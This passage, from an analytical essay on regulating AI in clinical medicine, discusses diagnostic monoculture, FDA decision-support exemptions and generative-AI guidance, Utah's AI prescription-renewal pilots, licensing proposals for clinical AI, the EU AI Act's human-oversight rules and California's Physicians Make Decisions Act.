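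Froomkin and colleagues warn of a "diagnostic monoculture", in which medicine relies on one mechanized way of diagnosing a group of diseases. Suppose the machine regularly mistakes a rare disease for a common one. Physicians treat the common disease, and the records that train the next version contain the same mistake. Froomkin and colleagues ask where the machine would then get the data to learn better. If a second machine chooses the treatments, all patients with these symptoms may receive the same one, so fewer records could show that another treatment would have worked.

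This problem is more serious when nothing besides the diagnosis can expose a mistake. Scans, operations and autopsies would eventually reveal mistakes about blocked arteries. Sepsis and many psychiatric conditions have no such independent test, so an error could last much longer. Developers also depend less on physicians' labels than they did in 2019, because they can train models on biopsy results or patients' later outcomes. That reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to notice which outcomes to measure.

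They consider many remedies, including control groups, competing teams, taxes on machine diagnosis and special exceptions in malpractice law. They prefer changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician, which would stop malpractice law from favoring diagnosis by machine alone. They admit this will be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the physician.

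The remedy has another drawback, which they also recognize. They imagine machines so good that a physician's intervention tends to make the diagnosis worse. Requiring physicians to intervene would then expose today's patients to more errors so that physicians can find the machine's mistakes and future patients can benefit. That may be justified, but patients should be told, and hospitals should look for a way to get the same benefit with fewer errors. For example, physicians could diagnose a random 2% of patients without seeing the machine's answer, and a specialist could investigate each disagreement before anyone acted on it. This would give some physicians continued practice at diagnosis and produce independent data, while the other 98% of patients would still benefit from the machine's accuracy.

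A physician's involvement in a diagnosis is meaningful only if the physician can freely disagree with the AI. If jurors side against physicians who disagree, requiring a physician for every diagnosis will mostly produce physicians who agree. Froomkin and colleagues saw this problem and called for new rules to reduce the legal risk of overruling the AI. Without such rules, the requirement would provide someone to sue but little independent judgment.

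### Deciding and answering for the decision

Parsons and Rodman are right that someone must answer for what happens to a patient, and that software can't, but this doesn't mean a clinician must make every decision. The company behind the retinal system can compensate patients, explain its testing and deserve blame for hiding a defect, even though no clinician reads the photographs. The people who decided to build, approve and use the system can answer for those decisions.

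A patient may also want an explanation that only someone familiar with her case can give. If the woman with the blocked artery survives surgery but loses most of her bowel, she may ask why no one offered her comfort care instead. A company can't answer that by describing how its program performs on average. The explanation she is owed depends on a person having asked what she wanted and taken it into account, so accountability does support a human decision for choices like this one.

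Given the third premise, hospitals have two honest options for decisions that depend on facts. They can give clinicians the time, information and legal protection to disagree with AI, and hold them responsible for their judgments. Or they can let an accurate system decide, and hold its developer and the hospital responsible. Asking a clinician to approve 240 plans a shift does neither, because the software makes the decisions and the clinician is still blamed for them.

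## How regulators separate support from replacement

Regulators can rarely tell whether a physician thought about an AI's treatment plan before approving it. Laws that treat supporting a clinician's judgment differently from replacing it therefore rely on things officials can check. Officials can test the software, for example by measuring how often it is wrong. They can also check how it is used, such as how long clinicians spend on each case, or read its label, meaning the developer's stated purpose for the product. Labels are the easiest to check, but developers write them, often with the law in mind.

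### Decision support that isn't a medical device

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Congress exempted some decision support software in December 2016 by changing the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

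- It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as an ECG machine.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or guidelines.
- Its purpose is to support health care professionals, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
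- Its purpose is also to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they decide.

The independent review requirement is close to the working definition of extension. But the statute, as the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes it, requires only that "it is not the intent that such health care professional rely primarily" on the recommendation. The program would therefore have the same legal status whether the careful or the hurried physician in the earlier example used it, and it wouldn't become a device if the hurried one clicked "order" without reading the basis for the recommendation.

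The requirement restricts the software somewhat. A program that printed only "operate" would fail, because a surgeon would have nothing to review. An LLM can easily pass by citing a guideline, since a surgeon can check whether the guideline exists and fits the patient, though nobody has to confirm that the surgeon does so.

The exclusion of images and signals depends on the software's inputs, so a developer can't avoid it by rewording the label. It also subjects tools that analyze images or signals to stricter regulation than some tools that give advice. A program that outlines a blocked artery on a scan is a device, even though a radiologist can check the outline by looking. An LLM that reads the radiologist's written report and recommends surgery could be exempt, even though the decision to operate is more consequential. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical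 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now looks favorably on software that uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary for the patient's report.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because a clinician can compare a recommendation with a guideline but can't retrace how a neural network got from thousands of pixels to a probability. The argument was stronger in 2016, when text-based programs mostly matched records to published rules. But an LLM's route from a patient's notes to a diagnosis is as hard to retrace as an image-analysis program's.

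The FDA also has to decide when a series of numbers becomes a "pattern". Software that relies only on discrete measurements generally qualifies for the exemption, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A single laboratory glucose result is therefore ordinary medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The distinction is workable, but it gives little indication of how much judging the software does.

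### One recommendation or several

The FDA interprets the exemption in guidance it last revised in January 2026. According to CITI Program, a research training provider, the FDA reads the condition about supporting professionals to mean that software may inform or influence a decision "without replacing or directing" the professional's judgment. Drug interaction alerts and prioritized lists of diagnoses usually qualify.

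Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single answer was a device, while software that gave a list could be exempt, presumably because a clinician with several options has to choose. But a hurried physician can take the first item, so the format of the output doesn't determine how it is used.

The 2026 guidance relaxes this. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will choose not to apply its device rules. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that such software is still technically a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* finds the change confusing, because both versions of the guidance exclude software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". The FDA has kept its reading of the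 statute but promised not to act on part of it, and it could withdraw that promise without new legislation.

The FDA also did not define "clinically appropriate", as Covington's lawyers observe. For the woman with the blocked artery, an urgent scan of the arteries may well be the only appropriate step. But deciding that takes clinical judgment, which the developer has to exercise in advance for every patient the software will be used on. When the software is wrong, its single recommendation was not the only appropriate option, and may not have been appropriate at all.

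The FDA also stopped treating software as failing the condition about supporting professionals just because it supports time-critical decisions. National Law Review notes the irony that the agency had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. The change could help makers of sepsis alerts. Time should still matter for independent review, though, because a physician who must act within a minute can't review much.

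### The FDA's two axes

The exemption was written for software with a fixed task, but an LLM can do many tasks in one conversation. On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a different approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on AI that produces text or other content. The paper has no legal force, and the FDA left open whether it would need new powers to carry out its ideas.

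The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides independence into four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency room carries a lot, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

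The four programs for the woman with abdominal pain would fall at different points on the first axis. The program that plots her lactate gives information, the one that recommends a scan directs an action, and the one that orders the scan acts autonomously. The version that holds its order for ten minutes formally acts under supervision, even if nobody reviews the case.

The proposal relies less on labels than the exemption does. An instruction would still be just as directive if the chatbot added "talk to your doctor." The FDA would also look at how realistic conversations develop, since a chatbot that begins with general information can end up telling a patient what to do. Unnecessary referrals would count as harm, so a chatbot couldn't earn a good safety score by sending everyone to the emergency room.

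To decide whether a product is good enough, the FDA is considering tests modeled on how medicine assesses clinicians. Physicians aren't tested on every case they might meet, and an LLM couldn't be either. The developer would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just the underlying model. These might check whether it recognizes an emergency in time, asks follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis, adjusts doses for poor kidney function, and gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

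Clinical confirmation would then take one of five forms. The developer could run the product on past patients' data, run it on live cases without showing clinicians its output ("shadow deployment"), have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the product's answers in real cases, or run a prospective study. One possible benchmark is "a median clinician in practice".

Shadow deployment measures accuracy safely, but it hides the output from clinicians, so it can't show whether they would defer to the product when it is wrong. A product that passed could still produce the pattern seen in the Nairobi clinics, where clinicians adopted much of the harmful advice. The benchmarks would partly cover automation bias, and the FDA is considering having clinicians review samples of real outputs after a product goes on sale. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in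 return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the two axes don't help a developer find out whether its software is a device in the first place, so that would still depend on the exemption's four conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the two frameworks are both concerned with independent review but don't match precisely.

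RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments arrived with competing advice. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. That position fits the two axes, but it is harder to reconcile with the policies AMA members adopted in June, described in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). A framework based purely on risk could allow autonomous software wherever a mistake would do little harm.

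The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also supported the two axes, but asked for objective criteria and worked examples so that two reviewers would place the same product at the same point. The Chamber warned that abrupt boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. It also opposed presuming that software for patients is riskier than software for professionals. The FDA is considering that presumption because it worries that patients are less able to notice a bad answer, and the Oxford chatbot trial gives that worry some support.

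### The eye exam and the refill

Regulators have already let software replace a clinician's judgment in a few cases. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the retinal system tested in the trial of 900 people with diabetes described earlier. It was the first device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The system tells the clinic either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the exam in 12 months.

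The authorization relied on a trial that tested both the software and its use. The researchers set the minimum accuracy before the trial began, and primary care clinic staff who had never photographed a retina took the pictures after a few hours of training. The label limited the system to adults with diabetes who had no known retinopathy, and excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. These limits matched the conditions of the trial, so the label described how the system had been tested as well as how it was intended to be used.

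Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, by contrast, can suspend enforcement of some state laws so that a company can try out a product. In January 2026 it announced that Doctronic's chatbot would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and asks about the patient's medicines and medical history. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor.

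Utah's Department of Commerce said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that the renewal program let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making". But the state AI office's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, calls renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". If renewing a prescription is administrative, the chatbot replaces very little judgment.

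The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) rejected that description. It learned of the program only after the launch and in April urged the state to suspend it immediately, arguing that every refill requires clinical decision-making. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient with a slowly bleeding ulcer might have no symptoms to report to a chatbot.

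In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic states that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. Doctronic has an interest in making that claim, but its chatbot should be judged against what physicians do with refill requests as well as what they ought to do.

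The agreement lets the chatbot renew about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement also protects any provider whose only part in a renewal is to be the "named prescriber". The state won't discipline that person for relying on the AI, even though they never dealt with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry a clinician's name when no clinician took part in the decision to renew it.

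In the first phase, however, a physician has to authorize every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. Reviewing physicians immediately agreed with about 66 of those and wanted more information about the other 6 or 7, which went to a second physician. In about 2 of these, neither physician found the renewal appropriate. When the AI referred a case to a physician on clinical grounds, reviewers thought the referral was overly cautious 31% of the time.

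These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. Only renewals that the first physician questioned got a second review, so that review could raise the agreement rate (from 91% to 97%) but not lower it. Utah set a stricter standard for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions before review becomes lighter. Doctronic's results would fall short of that, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

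About three months after the launch, the AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. It has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list, begun an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the licensing board. In August 2026 the pilot, which had been announced as autonomous, was still in its first phase, with a human in the loop. Doctronic plans to review 10% of cases in the second phase. The agreement, signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

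Utah has gone further with other companies. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. By October 9, there were four pilots and two large health systems had joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, had warned of such growth in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, though she considered most of Doctronic's drugs low risk.

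It isn't clear that Utah has the authority to allow all this. States license medical professionals, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice, which would put it under state control, and wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The exemption for decision support applies to software for professionals, so it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that deals directly with patients. The chatbot would need the FDA's permission if it counts as a device, or a license that no state yet gives to software if it counts as a practitioner.

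### A medical license for software

In JAMA in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a framework for licensing clinical AI. Despite their later dispute, Wachter and Emanuel could both support a license, since an AI would have to qualify for one. Innolitics reports that the FDA cites the proposal as a source for its competency tests.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, describes one of several long-term models sketched by the state's AI office. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules from then on. The residency would resemble Doctronic's first phase, with supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates.

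A license would suit an LLM better than device clearance in one respect, because clearance is tied to a defined use and an LLM can be put to almost any use. But licensing exams work for physicians partly because people who have the abilities tested usually have related ones too. Someone who can manage kidney failure on an exam will almost certainly notice that a patient can't be both pregnant and due for prostate screening, but an AI that passes the same exam may not. The Chamber made a related objection when it asked the FDA to test performance on specific tasks and avoid claims of general "competency".

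Regulators might also hesitate to suspend an AI's license, because doing so could leave a whole state's patients without the AI overnight, whereas suspending one physician's license affects that physician's patients. And while a physician changes little from year to year, a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot in an afternoon, so the license would have to specify which changes require a new exam.

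### Rules about the human

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI as well as for the AI itself. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

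These rules cover the software's design and part of its use. They don't require anyone to approve each output, so an autonomous retinal exam could comply if trained staff monitored it and could intervene. A hospital can also use software that meets the design requirements but allow only two minutes per treatment plan.

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk when an independent body has to assess the device before sale, which is usual for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply its duties for high-risk AI to these devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14, which requires human oversight, wouldn't apply directly. Under either timetable, device makers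 did not yet have to comply with Article 14 in December 2026.

Since January 2025, under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, only a physician or another qualified licensed professional may deny, delay or change care because a health plan considers it medically unnecessary. AI may help with the review, and the law doesn't bar it from approving care. Earlier federal instructions to health plans on using AI were only guidance, according to the AMA's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation*.

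The California law concerns payment, but deciding that a patient doesn't need a scan is still a judgment about that patient. The law regulates use more directly than the FDA's exemption does, because the reviewer has to consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds each rejecting claims that a simple computer program had flagged. Nobody can consider a patient's history in that time, so California could act against reviews like those if its regulators ask how long each one took.
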